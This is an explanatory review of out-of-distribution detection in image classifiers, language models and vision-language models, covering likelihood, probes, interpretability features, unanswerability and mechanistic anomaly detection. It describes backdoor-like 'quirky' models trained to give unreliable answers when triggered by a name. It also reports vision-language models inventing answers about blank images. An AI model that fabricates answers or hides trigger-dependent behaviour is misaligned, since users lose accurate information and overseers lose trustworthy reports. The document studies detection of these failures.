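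Another explanation is that in high-dimensional space, the point where a model's density is highest can be unlike anything the model would generate. Suppose the density is a standard bell curve in each of 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The log density then falls by half the squared distance from the centre. Samples from the model have a squared distance of about 3,072, so their log density is about 1,536 below the peak. Images from another source with the same centre but half the standard deviation have a squared distance of about 768, so their log density is only about 384 below the peak. The model therefore assigns these images a much higher density than its own samples, even though it would almost never generate one. They lie outside the typical set, the region where nearly all the model's samples fall.

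This suggests flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. In results listed by Barkley and colleagues, such a test raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers to 0.870, and a method that looks at several statistics of the model reaches 0.955. Comparing likelihoods between models gives only 0.064, and combining several models gives 0.143. All four methods do poorly when the OOD data is CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 other categories, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57.

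Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. For example, the point at the centre of the bell curve is very atypical if you measure its distance from the centre, but perfectly typical if you measure the average of its coordinates.

Their main objection applies to any likelihood, even a perfect model's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD increases with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of ordinary data supplies only the denominator. They illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary inputs, centred on 0, and one for OOD inputs, centred on 2. A model that has learned the ordinary distribution exactly gives −3 a low density, although an input that far left is almost certainly ordinary. Ranking inputs by this model's density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose curve lies far to the left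 of all the data, does better. Its density falls as the input increases, so its ranking reaches 0.92, the highest AUROC any score can achieve here.

A good likelihood may also depend on irrelevant details. If a dataset contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that learns how common each breed is will typically treat a dog as 100 times more OOD-like than a cat, which doesn't help to detect inputs that are neither.

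### Uncertainty about a label

Li and colleagues make a similar argument about classifiers. Scores from the logits measure how uncertain the network is about which of its labels to assign, and distance scores measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. Neither measures the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution. They think a better formula can't fix this, because learning to tell cars from trucks doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

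A classifier can have low confidence on an ordinary input. Many ImageNet photos show several things, so more than one label is correct, and classifiers are less confident on them than on other ImageNet photos. When Li and colleagues compared only these photos with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

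Models can also be confident about inputs unlike their training data. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. Larger ImageNet classifiers were so confident about striped textures that the logit scores detected them no better than chance. Across 14 image models and three OOD datasets, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ordinary images. Random guessing would miss 95%, so the scores contain some information, but not enough to detect OOD images reliably.

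Their result for text is worse. They took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave it sentence pairs based on image captions. The miss rate was about 95%, so the scores were useless. The result is also harder to interpret, because the task was the same and only the source of the sentences had changed. That makes this a covariate shift, like the pencil sketch of a dog.

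Distance scores fail when OOD inputs have the same activations as ordinary ones. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. The network may have learned to recognise animals rather than cats specifically.

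They also tried to find out how much of the error was due to the score and how much to the activations. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of ordinary and OOD activations, and treated its remaining errors as irreducible. Some of those errors may be reducible, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one can't. But the oracle did considerably better than Mahalanobis distance, so at least some of the error was due to the score. Much of the gap came from irrelevant directions in the activations, which add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of anomaly to expect.

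This also limits the obvious remedies:

- Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers improved detection on most of the OOD datasets Li and colleagues tried. It also cost over 10% in accuracy on altered versions of ordinary images.
- Adding an "anything else" category works if the examples in it resemble the later anomalies. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", went on to flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
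- Bayesian methods measure how uncertain the network is about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulates, though OOD inputs don't become any rarer.

One can accept most of this evidence and still think the paper's title overstates the case. A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity is correlated with the right one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Their use of Bayes' rule also makes the right question hard to answer with any method, because the ratio requires p(x | OOD), and nobody knows the distribution of all the strange inputs a model might encounter. They also say that the definition of OOD is ultimately up to the user. Every detector therefore relies on a guess about which differences matter, and they show that with the usual scores, this guess depends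 on whatever the classifier happened to learn.

### The absence of the familiar

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed a related idea, the familiarity hypothesis, to explain why detectors work as well as they do. On their account, a detector responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A photo of a strange object contains few of the features that the network learned for its categories, so no logit gets very high. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adopts this vocabulary, using "familiarity score" for a score that ranks inputs by whether they belong to a known category, such as the maximum softmax probability.

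If the hypothesis is right, these scores should detect some anomalies much better than others. A blank image lacks familiar features, so it is a good candidate for detection. A five-legged dog has all the features of a dog, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the extra leg to lower the logits. A photo of an ordinary car next to an unfamiliar machine should also be scored as ordinary, because the car supplies the familiar features.

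Several of the failures Li and colleagues describe fit this pattern. Dogs passed as cats when the network had learned features the two share, and stripes may have passed because they are a familiar feature of zebras. The hypothesis fits Mahalanobis distance less well, because the distance grows both when a feature is unusually strong and when it is missing. But even this distance can't reflect a feature the network never learned to compute.

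### Detection without labels, and with larger models

A network that learned a richer set of features might do better. Barkley and colleagues tested this with models trained on large amounts of unlabelled data, which they used without further training. They do not discuss Li and colleagues' criticism, but their results come closest to answering it, because their detectors don't depend on a classifier trained only on the ordinary categories.

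Their simpler detector is Mahalanobis distance without the categories. It computes a single mean and a single covariance matrix from the activations of ordinary examples, and scores a new input by its distance from that mean. The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model with about 8 million parameters on the same activations. This model estimates the slope s of the log density at a point, meaning the direction and rate at which the density rises, and a measure of curvature κ. The detector then computes

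T = ‖s‖² / κ

For a standard bell curve in many dimensions, T is about 1 for typical points. The usual value may differ for real activations, so the detector measures T on ordinary examples and flags inputs whose T is unusual compared with those values.

The study covers 59 combinations of model and task. Its image models include three sizes of DINOv3, and its language models include three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). For text, the researchers averaged the activations over all input tokens. The table gives the AUROC of the simpler detector, with DINOv3 for image datasets and Qwen3 for text datasets.

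| Ordinary inputs | OOD inputs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet, 200 categories | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet, 200 categories | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its list | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
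| Film reviews (SST) | Text from other sources | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |

The improvement on CIFAR-100 is striking because the repaired likelihood methods barely beat chance there. Larger models improved detection on SSB-hard and NINCO, two OOD image sets chosen to be difficult. The choice of detector also mattered less as models grew. On these two sets, the average gap between detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small DINOv3 to 0.005 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that how a model arranges its activations now matters more than the formula applied to them.

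Larger models weren't always better at detection. Detection of house numbers got slightly worse with size, though it was already nearly perfect in the smallest model. On film reviews, the much older language model BERT reached 0.965 with the simpler detector, better than any of the Qwen3 models. Three sizes per family are also few for judging a trend, and 4 billion parameters is small for a current language model.

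A detector with an AUROC of 0.865 can also miss many OOD images. If its scores for ordinary and OOD images followed bell curves of equal width, as in the standard model of signal detection theory, it would miss slightly more than half of the OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Li and colleagues also found high miss rates on ImageNet-OOD, where the softmax score's miss rate fell from 83% with a small classifier to 56% with the largest model they tested, a predecessor of DINOv3.

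As with CLIP, these results may have little to do with whether the inputs were unfamiliar to the model, because the researchers chose the reference set. DINOv3 was presumably trained on many images of house numbers, and a request outside an assistant's list may be an ordinary sentence about a subject the designers left out.

Familiarity with OOD inputs sometimes makes them easier to separate from ordinary ones. The photos in ImageNet-OOD come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and Li and colleagues saw a jump in AUROC for classifiers that had trained on that collection first, though their accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The higher AUROC therefore can't have meant that the photos were newer to these classifiers.

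In their test for detecting wrong answers, Liu and colleagues did not have the mean activation over the language model's training data, so they substituted the point where all tokens get logits as nearly equal as possible, which is zero for their Llama model. One of their scores reached an AUROC of 0.66 with this substitute and 0.63 with a mean computed from the benchmark's training questions. Neither AUROC is high, and both measure how well the score detects wrong answers, which a model can also give to ordinary questions.

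### A score the model need not use

As with probes, a researcher computes these scores from outside the network, which need not use them. For example, the logits (8, 1, 0) and (3, −4, −5) have energies of −8.0 and −3.0, so the energy score might well flag the second set. But the differences between the logits are the same in both sets, so the softmax function produces identical probabilities, and the classifier's answer cannot depend on the gap in energy.

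To compute a distance score, the researcher also supplies a mean and covariance estimated from many recorded examples. The network does not have to store these statistics or compare new inputs with them.

Barkley and colleagues suggest using their detector to screen prompts for a language model. It would examine the activations for a prompt and could reject the prompt before the model writes anything, adding about 5.4 milliseconds with the largest Qwen3 model in the study. This could be a sensible safeguard, but the detector would be a separate program, and its warning wouldn't show a user what the language model would have answered or mentioned. The same is true of EigenTrack, which Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, developed for language and vision-language models. It summarises how a model's activations vary from moment to moment and passes the summary to a trained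 classifier, which gives the warning.

A poor score also doesn't prove that the network's activations are the same for anomalous and ordinary inputs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the oracle found differences that Mahalanobis distance had largely missed in the same activations. Later layers of a network could in principle use such differences, since they learn their own weights and aren't limited to formulas researchers have devised.

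## What inside a language model responds to unfamiliar or odd text?

A language model already computes one possible anomaly score, the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This score doesn't require a separate reference set because the model's own predictions take its place. Researchers have also found narrower signals in the model's activations that respond to unfamiliar names or to questions that a text doesn't answer. By changing some of these signals, researchers showed that they affect the model's answers.

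### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token wₜ, in bits, is

s(wₜ) = −log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

and the perplexity of a text of T tokens is 2 raised to the power of their average surprisal:

PPL = 2^[(s(w₁) + … + s(w_T)) / T]

Liu and colleagues use natural logarithms and powers of e, which gives the same perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

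Take the sentence "She put milk in her coffee", and a version that ends in "piano". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| She | 1/32 | 5 |
| put | 1/128 | 7 |
| milk | 1/256 | 8 |
| in | 1/2 | 1 |
| her | 1/4 | 2 |
| coffee | 1/2 | 1 |
| piano (instead of "coffee") | 1/65,536 | 16 |

With "coffee", the six tokens total 24 bits, an average of 4, so the perplexity is 16. With "piano", they total 39 bits, an average of 6.5, so the perplexity is about 91. The odd word stands out much more clearly in the list of surprisals than in the perplexity. "Piano" is 32,768 times less probable than "coffee", but the perplexity rises less than sixfold. In a text of 600 tokens that averages 4 bits per token, the same swap would raise the perplexity from 16 to only 16.3.

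Surprisal can be high when nothing is wrong, as with lottery numbers. Ten random digits in a parcel number carry at least 33 bits on average, twice as many as "piano", however the model splits them into tokens. One remedy is to subtract the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the average surprisal expected under the model's own probabilities. A random digit's entropy and surprisal are both about 3.3 bits, so the difference is close to zero, but the difference for "piano" stays large because the model's prediction was fairly definite. Subtracting entropy doesn't help when the model strongly predicts one ordinary continuation and the text contains another. After "the basketball player Michael", a model may strongly predict "Jordan", and any other surname will look anomalous.

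Surprisal can also be low for nonsense. Noam Chomsky made up "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" in the 1950s as a grammatical sentence that means nothing, and it is now so famous that a language model will probably predict the last word easily. Less famous nonsense can be fluent too. Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, but in the question "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", each word follows naturally from the ones before, so the question can be wrong without containing an improbable token.

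A model writes by choosing tokens it rates as probable, so its own mistakes are especially likely to look fluent. This may partly explain why perplexity was such a weak detector of wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found a related problem with unanswerable questions. In five models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong answers or answers to unanswerable questions, but it barely distinguished between the last two groups. Confidence mostly measures whether the model answered correctly, so deciding whether it should try to answer a question requires another signal.

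### A similar signal in the brain

The N400, the brain response to words that fit their context badly, behaves much like surprisal. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks". About 400 milliseconds after "socks" appeared, the voltage on the scalp dipped further than it did after a sensible ending. They later found that the dip is also larger for sensible but unexpected words. Frank and colleagues (2015) found larger N400s for words with higher surprisal, meaning words to which language models had given a lower probability.

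But the N400 is more selective than surprisal. When Kutas and Hillyard ended a sentence with the expected word in unusually large type, they saw a later positive wave instead of an N400. Grammatical errors, which also raise surprisal, typically produce a later positive wave too, and some errors of meaning can do the same. Kuperberg and colleagues (2003) gave people sentences such as "For breakfast the eggs would only eat…", and the verb produced hardly any extra N400, presumably because eggs, breakfast and eating are so closely related.

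The N400 also doesn't always depend on whether a sentence is true. Fischler and colleagues (1983) found that it was small at the end of "A robin is not a bird", which is false, and larger when a sentence correctly denied that a robin belongs to some unrelated category. A language model that handled "not" properly would assign a higher probability to the true endings than to the false one. Older models didn't always handle it properly. Ettinger (2020) found that BERT's top predictions after "A robin is not a" included "bird".

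The brain's response mostly follows how easily a word's meaning fits with what came before, while surprisal combines spelling, grammar, meaning and factual knowledge in a single number. Researchers have to look at a language model's activations to find out whether it separates these factors internally.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

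x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction and each aᵢ is its strength for the current input. Most of the strengths are zero, which makes it easier to find out what each direction responds to. Researchers call these directions features or latents.

The team asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. These labels are rough because a model can guess a fact correctly. For each feature, they computed how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They ranked the features by this difference in each feature's worst category, so a top feature had to work for all four. The best ones were in the middle layers.

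The feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", on the film "20 Angry Men" and on the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The words in the last two are common, so the feature doesn't respond only to rare tokens. It was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. But it responds to unfamiliarity rather than oddness, since it was also active on "Wilson Brown", an ordinary name for a made-up player.

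The team then tested whether these features affect the version of the model that has learned to chat, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that follow the question:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented a birthday and a baseball career for Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Random features added at the same strength served as a comparison. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation vector, so they may push the model into states it rarely enters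 on its own.

The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and some of them retrieve facts about a name when the model is about to answer. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model yes-or-no questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" The model tended to answer "yes" even for names it knew nothing about. Adding the unknown-name direction to known names made "yes" less likely, and adding the known-name direction to unknown names made it slightly more likely. This is some evidence that a self-report can depend on the same signal as a refusal, but the signal affected the self-report much less than the refusal.

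### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how such signals might produce a refusal. The researchers broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into features and traced how strongly each feature drives or inhibits others on a given prompt.

When asked "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word.", the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, outside the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". Training on raw text rewards guessing, so something in the chat model must prevent it.

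In the refusal, the researchers found a group of "can't answer" features. These are on by default because they receive input from features that are active on any prompt in the chat format. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthen them, and those name features seem to be on by default for any name. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

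The team tested this account by changing the features' activity. Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to expectation, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and say that the cases they present are ones where their method worked.

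When this circuit misfires, the model can make up an answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name is familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention, and the "known answer" features stayed inactive.

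The circuit seems to use the familiarity of a name as a proxy for having the answer. The researchers are unsure whether it reflects any deeper access to what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the name. It resembles Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis about image classifiers, because the model refuses when nothing familiar suppresses the refusal. If the comparison holds, the circuit has the same weakness as those classifiers. A strange question about Michael Jordan still contains his name, so the circuit gives no reason to expect the model to object.

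### Unanswerable questions

Some questions are unanswerable regardless of what the model knows, because the text they refer to doesn't contain the answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models of that time a passage and a question, and checked whether each model tried to answer. They scored the results with F1, which balances the share of unanswerable questions the model declined against the share of its refusals that were justified.

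| Model and questions | Model's behaviour | Behaviour with a hint | Linear probe, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B), SQuAD | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Flan-T5 (11B), Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B), MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML (30B), Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 |

Researchers tested the models with and without a hint, an instruction that told them what to reply if a question had no answer. Without the hint, the models answered nearly everything, but a linear probe on the last layer, trained on only 800 examples, could usually tell which questions were unanswerable. Adding the hint barely improved the probe. This suggests that the activations contained the information even without the hint, and that the models mostly needed an instruction to use it.

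More evidence came from answers that the models generated but didn't output. A model can keep several candidate answers as it writes and output only the most probable one. Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD rose from 50.1 to 65.4 when it kept three candidates for each question and the researchers counted a refusal anywhere among them as its answer.

The probe may have learned something simpler than unanswerability. In two of the three datasets, the researchers made questions unanswerable by replacing the right paragraph with a similar one, so the probe could rely on how well the question and passage match. They compared it with a probe on the first layer, which did much worse, but this comparison can't rule out the simpler explanation because the first layer has no information about the surrounding text. It is more reassuring that probes trained on one dataset worked on the others, although less well.

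Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, applied the same idea to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B and added a causal test. For each layer and several token positions just before the answer, they subtracted the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones. They then added each resulting direction to the activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they measured how far its activations extend along that direction.

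The direction caught about 84% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 82% in Gemma on the dataset it came from, slightly less than a trained classifier. On other datasets, the classifier's hit rate fell by an average of 30.2%, while the direction's fell by only 7.4%. Scores for answerable and unanswerable questions remained separated across datasets, but the best threshold changed, so a user would still need labelled examples from each new source to set it. In a manual check of 100 apparent mistakes, 26 were due to wrong labels in the data.

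The direction transferred fairly well to questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as philosophical questions or ones on which scientists disagree, with F1 scores of 71% to 79% after the threshold was reset. It reached only 59% to 62% on questions with a false presupposition, like the one about Einstein's second Nobel Prize. These results suggest that unanswerability should not be treated as a single property. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) accordingly distinguishes questions that are missing information, questions whose passage is missing information, and questions that nobody could answer.

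Lavi and colleagues chose their direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable", so it may represent that the model is about to refuse rather than that something is wrong with the question. Adding it at full strength made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains one probe on whether a maths problem can be solved and another on what the model says about it, then compares their directions to try to separate the two signals.

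### Ordinary questions, unusual processing

A model can process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses a model's internal activity to look for such cases without requiring anyone to specify in advance what could go wrong.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this on "quirky" models. It had trained them to answer as accurately as they could if the name Alice appeared in a prompt, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule if the name was Bob. A typical question was whether Alice, or Bob, thinks a certain city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The detector learned what is normal from easy questions with Alice's name, and then had to pick out the ones with Bob's name from a set of harder questions. In the original 2023 experiments, the average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close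 to 0.99 where the model had learned the quirk well.

Every normal prompt here contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score just by responding to the name, as EleutherAI points out in a later update. A high AUROC needn't mean that the detector had found anything unusual about how the model worked out its answer. The team therefore made up 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that weren't in their training examples. On Mistral 7B, the best detector given only normal examples used Mahalanobis distance and had an average AUROC of 0.87. A detector that was also given the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94.

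Detector performance varied a lot between models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral reached only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average was below 0.8 and many were near chance. These figures exclude models that had failed to learn the quirk. On some tasks, the test questions also differed from the training examples in an unintended way. For example, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The researchers conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

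The new names don't fully remove the original worry. To behave differently for the two groups of names, the model has to represent which group a name belongs to, and a detector could respond to that alone. On Mistral, the best detector did almost as well when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed (0.93) as when they differed (0.96), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. A good detector of unusual processing would give this result, but so would a detector of Bob-like names.

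*Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) applies similar tools to conversations that go off topic. Pan ran statements about AI through two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, and fitted a boundary around the resulting activations. A prompt counts as out of context if its activations fall outside the boundary. For example, "What are the components of an LSTM cell?", a question about a type of neural network, should fall inside the boundary, and a request for a margarita recipe should fall outside it.

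Pan reports strong performance at several layers, but the evidence is thin. The test set had only ten prompts of each kind. Random guessing would get at least 15 of 20 right about one time in 50, so with dozens of layers to choose from, some could reach that score by chance. The study also doesn't compare its method with a list of technical words, which might have done as well. As with CLIP, the result also depends on the choice of reference set, since a request for a margarita recipe is odd only if the conversation is supposed to be about AI.

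### Which signals change what a model does?

Adding a signal to a model's activations shows that the signal can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it, especially if the added signal is much stronger than any that occurs naturally. Removing the signal gives better evidence of whether the model relies on it.

Ferrando and colleagues altered the smaller Gemma's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction, and the model refused far fewer questions about unknown entities. Together with the steering results, this is good evidence that the unknown-name signal helps cause refusals. In Anthropic's experiments with Karpathy's name, suppressing the "known answer" features undid a mistake the model had made without any intervention. This also supports a causal role, but the experiments cover only a few prompts.

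The evidence on unanswerable questions is also causal but harder to interpret. Slobodkin and colleagues erased from the last layer of Flan-UL2 everything a linear probe could use to predict whether a question was answerable. The model's F1 for declining SQuAD questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while its F1 for answering the answerable ones hardly changed, from 94.1 to 91.8. But the last layer directly determines the next token, so the erasure may have partly removed the refusal itself rather than a signal that leads to it. Lavi and colleagues intervened near the middle of their models, which leaves more processing between the signal and the answer. When they subtracted the direction they had identified for unanswerability, the models declined only 19.4% of the unanswerable questions.

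Researchers have shown only that they can read the other signals. Nobody in the quirky-model or conversation studies changed the activity that the detectors pick up to see whether the answers changed. The same is true of another feature that Ferrando and colleagues found, which is active on phrases like "for reasons unknown" and predicts a model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. A successful probe doesn't show that a signal affects the answers, because the direction that best reveals a property may not be the one that best changes behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out to test whether the two directions are the same.

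Surprisal, which measures how improbable a word was under the model's prediction, is an odd case because it comes from the model's own output. A model can compute a prediction at every position in a prompt, but it needs only the last one to choose its next token. To get a word's surprisal, somebody has to compare the word with the prediction made just before it. Later layers could make a similar comparison, since they have access to information from earlier positions, but a high surprisal doesn't show that they do.

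## Do vision-language models say when an image is missing or odd?

Removing an image takes away the evidence for an answer without changing the question. Vision-language models are therefore convenient for comparing what a model detects with what it reports, because researchers can measure both on the same inputs.

### A thousand questions with the picture blacked out

Hong and Quan drew 1,000 questions and their pictures from existing test sets. Of these, 350 are about whether an object is present, 250 about where something is, and 150 about how many of something there are, while the other 250 require outside knowledge as well as the picture. Nine VLMs answered every question separately with the original picture, a black one, random noise and an unrelated picture. The study used only models with public weights because its scores require full output probabilities, which outsiders can't get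 from closed models.

The latent anomaly detection score (LAD) is based on how much the black picture raises the probability of statements like "The image is completely black", of which the researchers wrote six. For each statement a, they computed S(a), its average log probability per token as a response to the question Q. Then

LAD = maxₐ [ S(a | black, Q) − S(a | real, Q) ]

The blank counts as registered if LAD exceeds 1.5. At that threshold, each token of the statement becomes about 4.5 times as probable on average, and a six-token statement as a whole becomes about 8,000 times as probable.

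The visual necessity score (VNS), their measure of use, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the real picture and with the black one:

VNS = KL( P(· | real, Q) ‖ P(· | black, Q) )

It averages over the 30% of positions in the response where the probabilities differ most, and its threshold is 1.0.

The competition score (CS) compares the model's own response R to the black picture with a*, the statement that gained most from the blackout:

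CS = S(R | black, Q) − S(a* | black, Q)

Hong and Quan use CS only to describe how strongly a response beats the statement. They use another language model to label whether each response contains a made-up answer. Its labels were right for about 95% of the 200 responses they checked by hand.

They then sort the 9,000 combinations of model and question into four categories:

| Category | LAD | VNS | Response to the black picture | Share |
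|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | up to 1.5 | any | any | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | above 1.5 | up to 1.0 | any | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | above 1.5 | above 1.0 | gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | above 1.5 | above 1.0 | refuses or mentions the blank | 47.8% |

"Visual sycophancy" is a slightly misleading name, because nobody pressures the model, and Hong and Quan say they don't mean it seeks approval. The shares also depend on the thresholds. Raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 reduces the share classified as visual sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%.

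Two people from outside the project read 150 of the responses without seeing the scores. LAD predicted which responses acknowledged a problem with the picture, with an AUROC of 0.885. The readers agreed on 25 responses in the visual sycophancy category, and 20 of these gave a direct answer with no hint that the picture was blank. With so few responses, the true share could plausibly be between about 61% and 91%.

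The averages hide very large differences between models. The table shows how often each model made up an answer or described things that weren't in the picture.

| Model | Black picture | Noise | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 15.1% |
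| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 45.8% | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% | 37.1% |

Some of these answers are plainly invented. One model, shown a black rectangle and asked where some fruit came from, answered that the fruit probably came from a grocery store, "as indicated by the presence of a grocery bag". Others are harder to fault. One model, asked whether there were skis in the picture, correctly answered that there were none. Another could say what the company Fidelity specialises in without seeing its logo. Both count as made-up answers in the table, though they show only that the model failed to report the blank image, not that it said anything false.

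### Bigger models and newer ones

Hong and Quan's conclusion that larger models of the same generation make up answers more often is true of Llama 3.2 but not of Qwen2.5-VL. With black pictures, Llama 3.2's rate rose from 45.8% for the 11-billion-parameter version to 76.4% for the 90-billion one. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the total rate of made-up answers fell slightly, from 45.8% to 40.4%. The visual sycophancy category grew from 25.5% to 40.1%, while the language shortcut category shrank from 27.5% to 4.7%, because the larger model's probabilities depended more on the picture and more of its made-up answers therefore passed the VNS threshold.

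The larger Qwen2.5-VL did far better than the smaller one when the pictures were noise instead of black, with a visual sycophancy share of 6.9% compared with 46.2%. These results don't establish much about the effect of size, because the two model families showed opposite trends. The researchers also ran the two largest models in a compressed 4-bit form, so the models differed in more than size.

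The difference between generations is much clearer. Both Qwen3-VL models refused or mentioned the blank in over 90% of cases, although the smaller one is about the same size as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hong and Quan suspect that changes to the later stages of training explain this, but they can't separate the effect of those changes from everything else that differs between the generations.

### How earlier versions counted refusals as inventions

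The first four versions of the paper reported that 75.9% of cases were visual sycophancy and that robust refusal never occurred. They used CS to decide whether a model had made up an answer, counting its response as made up if it was more probable per token than the best statement about the blank.

This test was almost bound to give this result, because a model's own response is nearly always more probable to it than a sentence somebody else wrote, even when that response is "The image you provided is completely black". CS was above zero in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that passed the first two thresholds, and 4,299 of those were refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B made up answers to only 1.1% of the questions, yet the old rule classified 98.9% of its cases as visual sycophancy. After the correction, models that are more accurate on real pictures show less visual sycophancy (a correlation of −0.65), whereas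 the earlier versions had reported more (+0.60).

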